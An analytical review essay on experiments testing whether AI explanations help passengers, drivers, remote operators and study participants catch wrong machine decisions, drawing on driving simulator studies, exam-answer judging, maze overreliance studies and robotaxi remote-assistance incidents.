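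The ride with many errors had 11 more wrong explanations than the ride with one error and was only 18 seconds longer. Passengers pressed the button 3.3 more times on average, or for roughly 30% of the additional errors if errors alone caused the extra presses. Some passengers presumably noticed a mistake but didn't press the button because they didn't feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Still, an operator who relied on the button to find faulty explanations would miss most of them.

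### What a passenger should do about a harmless error

The errors that Omeiza and colleagues exposed were harmless by design, so whenever participants wanted to take over, the car was driving properly. On a real road, some recognition errors would lead to bad decisions, and whether exposing errors helps depends on how often that happens.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous decision in every 1,000, and half of those decisions come with a visible mistake in the explanation. Suppose also that 5% of all explanations contain a visible mistake, about the rate on the better of the two specific rides. When a passenger hears a mistake, the chance that the decision is dangerous is

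$$\frac{0.001\times 0.5}{0.05}=0.01.$$

That is ten times the usual risk, so the mistake is useful information. An engineer who can review only a few recordings should start with the ones that contain a mistake. But a passenger who hit an emergency stop at every mistake would stop unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, and stopping suddenly in traffic is also dangerous.

A better response is to pay closer attention. One passenger said that, after several wrong explanations, they wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. Another would have wanted more control at traffic lights after hearing the car get them wrong. That passenger had used the errors to work out where the car was weak, which is closer to good verification than a general loss of trust.

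The eye-tracking data are hard to interpret, so they don't settle whether others also paid more attention. Omeiza and colleagues measured how far each passenger's gaze was from that of a researcher who took the same rides and kept looking at the lane ahead and any road users that were mentioned. The average distance was smallest on the ride with many errors, which could mean those passengers were watching the road more closely. But the paper's discussion describes that ride as the one with higher divergence, perhaps because it had more frequent peaks. The comparison also relied on a single researcher, who knew every scenario in advance.

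### Ratings of other kinds of explanation

Several other experiments compare forms of explanation and rely mainly on what people report afterwards. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed 270 people online clips of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. The clips came with a rational explanation, an affective one or none, and viewers rated their trust, satisfaction, perceived risk, emotional experience and intention to use such a car. Hong, Kim and Lee put 70 people in a simulator where the car behaved unexpectedly, with or without written and spoken explanations, while some of them did another task.

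Both experiments have a condition without explanations, which the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues and by Omeiza and colleagues lacked. Hong and colleagues also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen. But unexpected driving isn't necessarily wrong. A passenger startled by hard braking may relax on hearing that a child has run into the road. If the car had braked for a shadow, that explanation would be false, and a passenger who was good at checking explanations would not relax. To tell useful reassurance from misplaced reassurance, an experiment needs both true and false explanations.

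Other researchers have worked on how to present explanations. *What and When to Explain?* tested visual explanations on real roads, showing them to passengers either constantly or only in risky situations. *What’s Happening* (2025) describes a system that combines a map, an overhead view of the traffic, text and a voice. Its stated purpose is to promote trust, so an increase in trust counts as a success whether or not the trust is warranted.

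### Understanding a crash after watching it

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first wanted to learn what passengers would ask. Seventeen people watched 30-second videos of real drives, some of which ended in a crash or near-crash, and then typed questions to what they believed was the car. A hidden researcher typed the replies.

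Participants asked more than 300 questions. About 18% of these contested a decision, for example by asking why the car had moved forward with another vehicle in front of it, and a similar share tested a guess about what had happened. Other questions were whether the light had been green when the car turned, or whether the car had detected another driver trying to merge. Someone trying to verify a decision would ask the same questions. The explanations in the earlier experiments did not allow for follow-up questions and could answer one only if the next sentence happened to do so.

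In the main experiment, 83 other people each watched six clips, three of crashes and three of near-crashes. The researchers divided them into four groups: one got no explanation, one read a fixed text after each clip, one could ask questions, and one got the fixed text and could also ask questions. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz of about 20 questions on each clip, and at the end a separate quiz on how self-driving cars work.

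| Explanation | Median score on the clips | Median score on self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.74 | 64 |
| Answers to questions | 58.33 | 64 |
| Fixed text | 65.07 | 64 |
| Fixed text and answers | 65.07 | 68 |

Both groups that read the fixed text understood the clips significantly better than the other two. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference, with or without the text. If the scores are percentages, the text added fewer than two correct answers per clip. On the second quiz, the only difference that came near statistical significance was between the group with both kinds of explanation and the group with none. The reported statistics imply that the analysis covered 74 of the 83 people.

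The videos came from a study of ordinary motorists, and no driving model drove the car or wrote the explanations. Experts had annotated each video and written an account of it, which Molaei and colleagues rewrote in the first person, as if the car were speaking. The language model GPT-3 answered participants' questions using the same expert annotations. One of its published answers attributes a near-collision to the car's attention being on communication, which sounds like a motorist distracted by a phone.

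The quiz questions also came from those annotations. They covered the weather, the type of road, the number of other motorists involved and whether the car had rolled over, and the fixed text contained many of the answers. A higher score therefore shows that people had read and remembered an accurate text. The text did give people information they couldn't otherwise get, because a video from the front of the car can't show everything in the annotations. But they had no reason to doubt the text, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed false information.

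One question came close to verification by asking who was at fault, with the self-driving car and the other driver among the options. But in one printed example, the fixed text includes the sentence "I was at fault in this driving incident," so anyone who had read it could answer correctly without judging the driving. The group that saw only the video had to judge for itself, so its score on this question would show how well people recognise bad driving unaided. Molaei and colleagues publish results for individual questions only for the quiz about self-driving cars.

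The researchers chose to measure understanding instead of asking people to guess which of the machine's decisions were wrong. They call such guessing a proxy task. Their choice is reasonable for teaching people about self-driving cars, which was their purpose. But a passenger deciding whether to accept a decision needs to spot wrong ones, and measuring understanding tests that ability only indirectly.

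After watching clips of six crashes and near-crashes, every participant also wrongly answered that self-driving cars cannot recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. The researchers attribute this critical attitude to the clips. People who see only failures may start to reject every decision, including the correct ones. An experiment on verification would be uninformative if it showed only bad driving or only good driving.

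GPT-3 correctly answered about 95% of participants' questions about the clip. Participants more often asked about self-driving cars in general, and it correctly answered only 60.6% of those questions in one group and 48.2% in the other. They may not have noticed this weakness. A passenger who tested the system with a question about the scene would usually get a correct answer, and might then believe a wrong answer about what the car can do.

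### Explanations and taking over

Drivers of partly automated cars sometimes have to take back control, so researchers can measure what they do as well as what they report. In an early simulator experiment, Koo and colleagues (2015) gave drivers a description of what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), a reason ("obstacle ahead") or both. According to Kaufman and colleagues, drivers were safest with both but preferred the reason alone. This is another reason not to rely on ratings, since people may not prefer the explanation that most helps them drive.

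*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a newer simulator experiment with 64 drivers. The car drove itself under certain conditions and sometimes handed control back to the driver, either as planned or without advance notice. Some drivers had a basic display and others an explanatory one. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten the time drivers needed to take over in either planned ($p=0.295$) or unplanned handovers ($p=0.340$).

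Drivers took over more smoothly with the explanatory display. The car's sideways speed varied 46% less, and its steering angle varied 58% less. This could matter when a driver takes the wheel just before a crosswalk, where a sudden swerve could send the car toward someone on the pavement.

The result for time doesn't rule out an effect of explanations. If half the drivers used each display, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. A car at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, but a delay of a few tenths could determine whether it stops before the crossing.

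The explanatory display had its largest reported effects on trust and perceived safety, which both rose by more than 1.4 standard deviations before, during and after the handover. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average driver with the explanatory display reported more trust than about 92% of those with the basic one. According to the dataset's description, the display may have worked by "calibrating appropriate trust". Trust is appropriate when it is high for a reliable car and low for an unreliable one, so a uniform rise doesn't show that trust became more appropriate. The description omits what the explanatory display showed and whether the car ever made a mistake.

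Takeover time has a more basic limitation as a measure of verification. When a takeover request is necessary, the driver should always take the wheel, so they have to act quickly and well but don't have to judge whether the car is right. An experiment could require that judgement by including unnecessary requests, or failures without any request.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) varied the accuracy of what drivers heard before a takeover. Thirty people drove a simulator with a voice assistant. Everything the assistant told one group about the driving situation was accurate, but only 67% of what it told the other group was. Everyone tried two versions of the assistant, one that gave the reason for an event straight away and one that gave it only if the driver asked. Drivers found the second version more natural and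 thought it responded faster.

Drivers who heard only accurate information took over faster with both versions. They also complied with more takeover requests, but only when they had to ask for the reason. This extends Kaufman and colleagues' finding about inaccurate information from ratings to behaviour. If the requests were justified, the inaccuracies took away time that drivers needed, but if some were not, part of the lower compliance was good judgement. Everyone could hear reasons, so the experiment compares ways of giving them and doesn't show what drivers would have done without any.

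### Failures without a warning

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, came much closer to testing verification. They studied *silent failures*, in which the car doesn't detect a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and gives no warning. The driver of such a car has to supervise it at all times. The researchers point out that earlier work on explaining driving decisions mostly assumed that the car had perceived its surroundings correctly. In a silent failure that assumption is false, and an explanation based on the same perception may be false too.

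Forty-eight drivers used a simulator with graphics overlaid on the road ahead. These were not written reasons but continuous displays of what the car had detected and what it planned to do:

- A *perception* display drew a labelled box around each detected object, in blue for pedestrians.
- An *intent* display drew the planned path for the next three to five seconds as a green line, along with the distance the car would need to stop.
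- A third group saw both displays, and a fourth saw neither.

Each traffic scenario had two versions. In normal operation, no box was missing and the green line avoided the hazard. In a silent failure, a box was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. There was no alarm, so these were the only signs of failure the car gave the driver. A driver with both displays could see that the woman at the crosswalk had no box around her and that the green line ran through the place where she was walking.

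A missing box is much easier to notice than an omission in a text, such as UniDrive's failure to mention the pedestrian in the lane. When boxes surround everything the car has detected, a pedestrian without one stands out, and the driver is already looking at that part of the road.

Boxes are less helpful for hazards that nobody can see yet. In one scenario, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car visible from about 70 metres away. At 50 km/h, that gives a driver about five seconds to suspect that someone may be there. Even when working perfectly, the perception display has nothing to mark until the pedestrian appears. The intent display could help earlier by showing that the driver's car isn't planning to slow down as it passes the parked one.

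Wang and colleagues found that the perception display improved situation awareness most, while the intent display increased trust most. Their analysis suggests that the displays helped drivers take over largely by improving awareness. It is less clear that more trust was a benefit, because they asked about trust during silent failures, and a driver who trusts the car more while it is heading for a pedestrian is in greater danger. The ratings could also mean that drivers trusted the display with good reason, because it had let them see the failure coming. A researcher could separate these possibilities by comparing the trust ratings of drivers who intervened in time with the ratings of those who didn't.

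The groups were also small. There were four display conditions and separate groups for day and night, so an even split would put six drivers in each combination.

*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* reports preliminary results from a similar approach. Each driver experienced different levels of reliability in a simulator, and some drivers also received explanations. The failures came from adversarial attacks, which deliberately manipulate what the car perceives. The benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack. That would make sense if some attacks changed the explanation and others, like some that Feng and colleagues tested, did not.

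### From takeovers to acceptance rates

Experiments that include both normal operation and silent failures can measure how often drivers accept the car's right decisions and how often they accept its wrong ones, and assessing verification requires both rates. A driver accepts a decision by not intervening. Researchers have to set a deadline for intervening, because braking after a collision is too late to count as catching the error. Wang and colleagues mainly report findings on awareness, trust and the quality of takeovers. The share of drivers who intervened in each version of each scenario, with and without the displays, would show directly whether the displays improved their judgement.

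For written explanations, a researcher could begin with videos, which are cheaper than a simulator. Viewers would watch a clip up to the moment the car commits to a maneuver, with or without the model's explanation, and decide whether to stop the car or let it continue. Some clips should show the car about to make a mistake, and these should include both kinds of bad decision from the previous section, those with an explanation that looks wrong and those with one that looks right. The explanations should be a driving VLA's own output for each scene, since errors that researchers invent, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, may be much easier to notice than the ones that models make.

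Such an experiment needn't be unusually large. Suppose half the participants see explanations and each person judges eight bad decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the acceptance rate from 45% to 55%, the researcher would need about 392 independent judgements per group, or 49 people. But one person's judgements aren't independent, because some people are generally more cautious than others. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of

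$$1+(8-1)\times 0.1=1.7,$$

to about 83 people per group. That makes 166 in total, fewer than Kaufman and colleagues recruited. The good decisions would need a similar number of judgements, which the same people could provide.

The frequency of failures is harder to make realistic. If a third of the clips show bad decisions, participants will expect trouble and look for it, unlike a commuter whose car has driven well for a year. The commuter may also have stopped reading the explanations, or come to treat a fluent one as a sign that nothing is wrong. An hour-long session can show whether people can use an explanation to catch an error when they are trying to. To learn whether they still catch errors after months of uneventful driving, researchers would have to follow the same drivers for that long and include an occasional failure in a simulator.

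## Experiments outside driving in which people judge whether a machine is right

Outside driving, researchers have often shown people a mix of right and wrong answers from a machine and recorded which ones they accepted. Most of the driving experiments did not include wrong answers. The tasks outside driving are exam problems, product reviews and mazes, so the results may not apply directly to judging predictions about pedestrians.

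### Exam problems with right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

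The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer, and the others also saw one of these:

- *Reasoning trace:* the full text that R1 generated before its answer.
- *Summary:* a second model's short version of that trace.
- *One-sided explanation:* an argument that the answer is correct. A third model wrote it on instruction, even when the answer was wrong.
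- *Two-sided explanation:* the same model's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

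Without an explanation, people were little better than chance at judging whether the machine was right. With reasoning traces, they accepted many more of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones.

The paper's figures for precision and recall allow a check on this. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, $a$. Precision, $P$, is the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half of all the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted is

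$$b=a\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With traces, a recall of 76.0% and a precision of 57.9% imply that people accepted about 55% of wrong answers ($b\approx55\%$). With no explanation, 60.9% and 53.3% imply about 53%. Traces therefore raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 2 points according to these figures, but the other set implies no change. Both sets imply a rise of about 15 points for right answers.

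Palod and colleagues nevertheless call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and write that both raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. This description fits the one-sided explanations better, since people who read them accepted more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones. Traces did not have this effect, so they did not simply make people more trusting.

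The paper's introduction goes further, stating that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided explanations. The researchers attribute the high rate without explanations to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same pool.

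### What the tests can support

Palod and colleagues compared every condition with two-sided explanations but never compared traces with no explanation, so their significance tests don't show whether people judged answers differently with traces than with no explanation. Two differences in people's judgements were significant. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower without an explanation than with a two-sided one ($p=0.032$), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one ($p=0.017$). Traces did not differ significantly from two-sided explanations on accuracy ($p=0.933$), on wrong answers accepted ($p=0.139$) or on right answers accepted ($p=0.072$).

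Even the two significant results are fragile. A simpler calculation in the same appendix gives intervals that include zero for both. The researchers also made twelve such comparisons, so one could easily have been significant by chance.

The published counts allow a rough comparison between traces and no explanation. People accepted 75 of 100 right answers with traces and 58 of 96 without. That difference would be statistically significant if all the judgements were independent ($p\approx0.03$), but each person made four of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. For wrong answers, the estimated change in acceptance is close to zero, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a noticeable increase in how often people accepted wrong answers with traces.

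Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They said one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for traces. But one-sided explanations also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

The published percentages also allow a comparison between traces that people found helpful and the rest. People accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful. The gap was much wider for the other traces, where they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Still, a developer who kept only the explanations that readers found helpful might remove the ones that were alerting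 them to errors.

One more result is relevant to passengers, who can usually see the road for themselves. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately correctly judged whether the AI was right 80.0% of the time without an explanation, but only 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy rose from 46.7% without an explanation to 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with a two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues don't give the number of judgements in each group, and the first group may have been very small. If the pattern is real, an explanation could distract a passenger who already has a good view of a pedestrian at the kerb.

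### An earlier dispute

Researchers were debating explanations and overreliance well before language models wrote out their reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a flaw in earlier experiments that had found a benefit from explanations. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

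The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The 1,626 participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words or phrases. For the law school questions, it was a one- or two-sentence reason. One researcher condensed the reasons for the correct options from a test preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone.

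Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall averages don't show. The law school result is especially relevant to models trained on rationales, because its explanations were written by a person and could still mislead.

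Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could have classified those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were obvious and people may have learned from them to rely on it less. A driving model that overlooks a pedestrian in plain view makes a similarly obvious mistake.

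Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose to overrely on AI after weighing the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. In their account, people have no reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much effort as the task itself. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes. For each maze, an AI named one of four exits as the real one, and its accuracy was usually 80%.

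A highlighted route to the exit reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. People given the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. In a further version, the highlighted route turned blue after it passed through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people tried this version.

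Unlike a driving model's explanations, these always let a careful reader find the AI's errors, because every wrong route crossed a wall. In traffic, the displays in Wang and colleagues' simulator experiment come closest to this, because a green line through a pedestrian is as clear a fault as a route through a wall. Most written explanations are more like the maze directions, since the reader has to match the words to the scene.

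Fok and Weld used the difference between mazes and other tasks to explain the conflicting results. They listed 29 tasks from published experiments and judged whether the explanation in each let people check the AI's answer. In the five tasks where it did, people with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough to produce that result without explanations.

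The pattern is striking, but the two researchers classified the experiments themselves after the results were public. They acknowledge that whether an explanation "enables verification" is a matter of degree, so some of their classifications are debatable. Their theory is also compatible with the modest gains that Palod and colleagues found, because a high-school graduate who can't solve a physics problem may still notice a step that doesn't follow.

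In another example from their paper, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible. UniDrive's sentence about a parked vehicle has the same problem, because it was accurate but left out the pedestrian in the car's lane.

### Arguments for and against

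Two-sided explanations address this weakness by giving readers a reason to look for what the main argument leaves out, but their record is mixed. Bansal and colleagues tested a simple version that highlighted evidence for the two most likely answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, it misled people less than one-sided highlighting when the AI was wrong, but people did better overall with one-sided highlighting. In the main experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. An adaptive version, which gave the opposing case only when the AI's confidence was low, also brought no significant gain.

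Palod and colleagues tested a much longer version, with up to 250 words for each side. In the example they print, the AI's answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might make in the calculation, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in the AI's answer. A reader might take such a weak objection as evidence that the answer is right. Two-sided explanations would then work only if the opposing case tended to be stronger when the answer was wrong, which the researchers didn't test.

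PSI already contains reasons for and against predicting that a pedestrian will cross, written by annotators who disagreed. A model could output the majority's prediction with the minority's best reason against it, although Jing and colleagues' training method makes this harder. A driver near the crosswalk wouldn't have time to hear both sides, but an engineer reviewing a recording could read them.

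### Newer studies and reviews

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested explanations on general-knowledge questions, supports the earlier finding about agreement. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. An inconsistency is useful because a reader can notice it without knowing the answer. In a driving model, the equivalent would be a stated manoeuvre that visibly differs from what the car is doing.

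*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined systems that let people ask an AI about its advice. It attributes part of the increase in overreliance to people's greater trust and their feeling that they understood the system better. This is a reason for caution about the approach Molaei and colleagues took with crash videos, which measured understanding instead of verification.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, got a more encouraging result with explanations that were truthful by design. Participants compared two answers to a question, one of which the researchers had made worse, and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with notes about the answers' quality and chose again. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. But the notes on the worse answers nearly gave away which answer was worse,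 for example by stating that a response "has no traceable origin". The experiment was also small, with 21 people, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

The researchers could write truthful warnings because they knew which answers they had weakened. A driving model can't generate a warning about a pedestrian it failed to detect. But a separate check could produce a similar warning, for instance by detecting that a camera is blocked.

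Reviews of many experiments find that explanations help little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Explanations improved performance only slightly over the AI's advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. However, the types compared were influential features, similar examples and small input changes that would alter the output, so the review provides little evidence about written reasons like those that driving models produce.

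Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that people may need practice before explanations help them. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, they did better by 0.30, although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

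Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared participants who received it with similar participants who didn't, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave immediate feedback on every case and still found no significant benefit from explanations, so feedback alone is not enough to make explanations help.

### A red light and an intention

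Suppose a car slows and its explanation is "Stopping because the light is red." Anyone who can see the signal can confirm the colour, and the law requires cars to stop at a red light. The explanation therefore lets a passenger verify the decision almost completely, even if the model slowed because the car ahead did. If the light is green, the passenger can reject the explanation at once.

The benefit may still be small. A passenger who is looking at the traffic light doesn't need to hear about it, just as people in the small mazes gained nothing from a highlighted route. Naming the signal would help more at a junction with six signals, where the passenger might not know which one applied.

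A decision to go is harder to verify than a decision to stop. One visible fact can be enough to justify stopping, but going is safe only if nothing is in the way, and no sentence can show that. "The light is green, so the car is moving off" may be true while somebody is still on the crosswalk. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in mazes, where a highlighted route that runs through a wall proves that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out.

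If the explanation is "She intends to wait," nobody in the car can see that intention, and a visible detail such as the pedestrian's phone doesn't settle what she will do next. Fok and Weld note that predictions about human behaviour often contain uncertainty that neither the person nor the AI can remove, and that this limits what any explanation can achieve.

Suppose, for example, that 100 women stand at the kerb in exactly the same way, all looking at their phones, and that 85 wait and 15 step out. The model predicts each time that the woman will wait. A passenger who has only the visible evidence can't tell the 15 wrong predictions from the 85 right ones, however the explanation is worded, because the scenes look the same. The passenger could catch every error only by rejecting all 85 right predictions too.

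Jing and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring predictions against the annotators' majority view, which a passenger could in principle work out from the scene. But knowing what other onlookers thought is less useful than knowing whether the woman is about to step out.

A driving model could also avoid relying on a forecast of whether a pedestrian will cross. "Slowing in case she steps out" requires only that she is near the road and might move, which a passenger can see. Slowing makes sense whether or not she crosses. The parts of a written explanation that people can verify are therefore likely to be the evidence about the pedestrian and the caution it justifies.

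### Less time and fewer errors

People in all of these experiments had far more time than a driver, who has about two seconds when 30 metres from the crosswalk. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a law school question. Palod and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes for eight problems and the questionnaires, or at most two and a half minutes per problem.

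In the framework that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, time is one of the things that deter people from checking, so a deadline should make them check less. An explanation that takes five seconds to check would help greatly with a large maze, but it is useless if the driver has to act sooner. Making people wait before they see the explanation, a known remedy for overreliance, is also impractical in a moving car. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, measures like this made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

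The rarity of driving errors is an even greater obstacle. In the exam study, half the answers were wrong. Suppose that a car makes one bad decision in 1,000 and that its passengers judge decisions as well as the two-sided group judged answers. They would have a 53% chance of catching the bad decision but would reject about 323 of the 999 good ones, or roughly 600 needless interventions for each error caught. At the no-explanation group's rates, there would be about 860. Traffic is much easier to judge than university entrance physics, so real passengers should do far better. But to keep needless interventions from outnumbering the errors they caught, they would have to reject fewer than one good decision in 1,000.

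Rare errors also weaken the incentive to check. The AI in the maze experiments was wrong at least one time in five. If a car is wrong one time in 1,000, checking has the same expected benefit only if each error costs at least 200 times as much, which is at least $100 compared with the 50-cent maze reward. A collision costs far more than that, so checking would still be worthwhile in principle, but the driver would have to check about 1,000 times for each error.

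Drivers would learn slowly from feedback for the same reason. A driver who accepts the prediction that a woman will wait finds out within seconds whether it was right, which is better feedback than most laboratory participants get. But a driver who passes ten crosswalks a day would see an error only once every 100 days. A driver who brakes never learns whether the car would have stopped by itself, so needless braking goes uncorrected.

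Fok and Weld question whether accepting a rare error should count as a failure. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, they think it is appropriate for an uncertain person to accept the AI's answer, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. They would judge people by whether they rely on whichever is more likely to be correct, given what they know at the time. By that standard, a passenger with no better view than the cameras should usually not intervene in a very reliable car's driving. The passenger may be more likely to be right when glare has blinded the cameras and the passenger can see the woman stepping off the kerb.

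## What remote staff, engineers and investigators use in practice

Companies that run driverless cars have remote staff help a car when it is unsure and engineers look for the cause when it goes wrong, rather than relying on passengers to judge the driving. Investigators sometimes check the engineers' account. All three groups work mainly with video, logs and drawings of what the car detected and planned. They also use explanations written by people, usually days or weeks after the event.

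### What a remote worker sees

In early 2026, seven American companies answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the software developer Nuro wrote little about what their staff see. The other five were more specific, and Waymo had already published details in *Fleet response* (2024).

| Company | What the vehicle sends | What the person can do |
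|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A question, live camera feeds and a 3D view of what the car has detected | Answer, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path |
| Motional | "Situational context and a proposed plan" | Approve the plan or suggest another |
| May Mobility | A driving choice outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approve the choice or suggest another |
| Zoox | A view of what the car detects and intends to do | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
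| Tesla | A request for help | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |

Staff at Motional and May Mobility come closest to verification, because they accept or reject a plan the vehicle proposes. Zoox's staff also see the car's planned actions, as some drivers did in Wang and colleagues' simulator. Waymo's staff may instead supply a missing fact, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. None of the seven letters mentions a generated explanation. Motional's "situational context" could include one, but Motional doesn't describe it further.

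Remote staff have more time than a driver near a crosswalk because the vehicle has often stopped before it requests help, but they still work quickly. Waymo puts the average time between a car's request and the reply at "a matter of seconds", including transmission, and the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. Waymo assesses its staff on correctness and handling time, so it must have figures on how often they are right, but it hasn't published them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies also refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

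These companies could run the experiment that the driving research lacks. Waymo already trains its staff on playbacks of real events. It could show half of the trainees generated explanations, some of them wrong, and compare how often each group answers correctly.

### When many cars ask at once

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up with requests from its cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

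Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It also says its cars recognised the dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. If so, staff were mostly confirming decisions that were already right.

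Explanations could make such a queue worse. If 70 people each take 10 seconds per request, together they answer 420 a minute. If they also spend three seconds reading a one-sentence explanation for each request, they answer about 320, unless the explanation helps them decide faster. Waymo addressed the queue by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars the context they would otherwise have requested from a person.

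### A wrong answer about a school bus

In one case documented by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, while three other vehicles passed the bus. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, and there was no crash.

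The answer should have been easy to verify, because it was daylight, the weather was clear, and the question was about visible objects, not anyone's intentions. The board's account is preliminary and doesn't explain the mistake or describe what was on the agent's screen. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so the agent could have missed them in a quick look. The agent may also have seen other vehicles passing and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. The question was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean either that this wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

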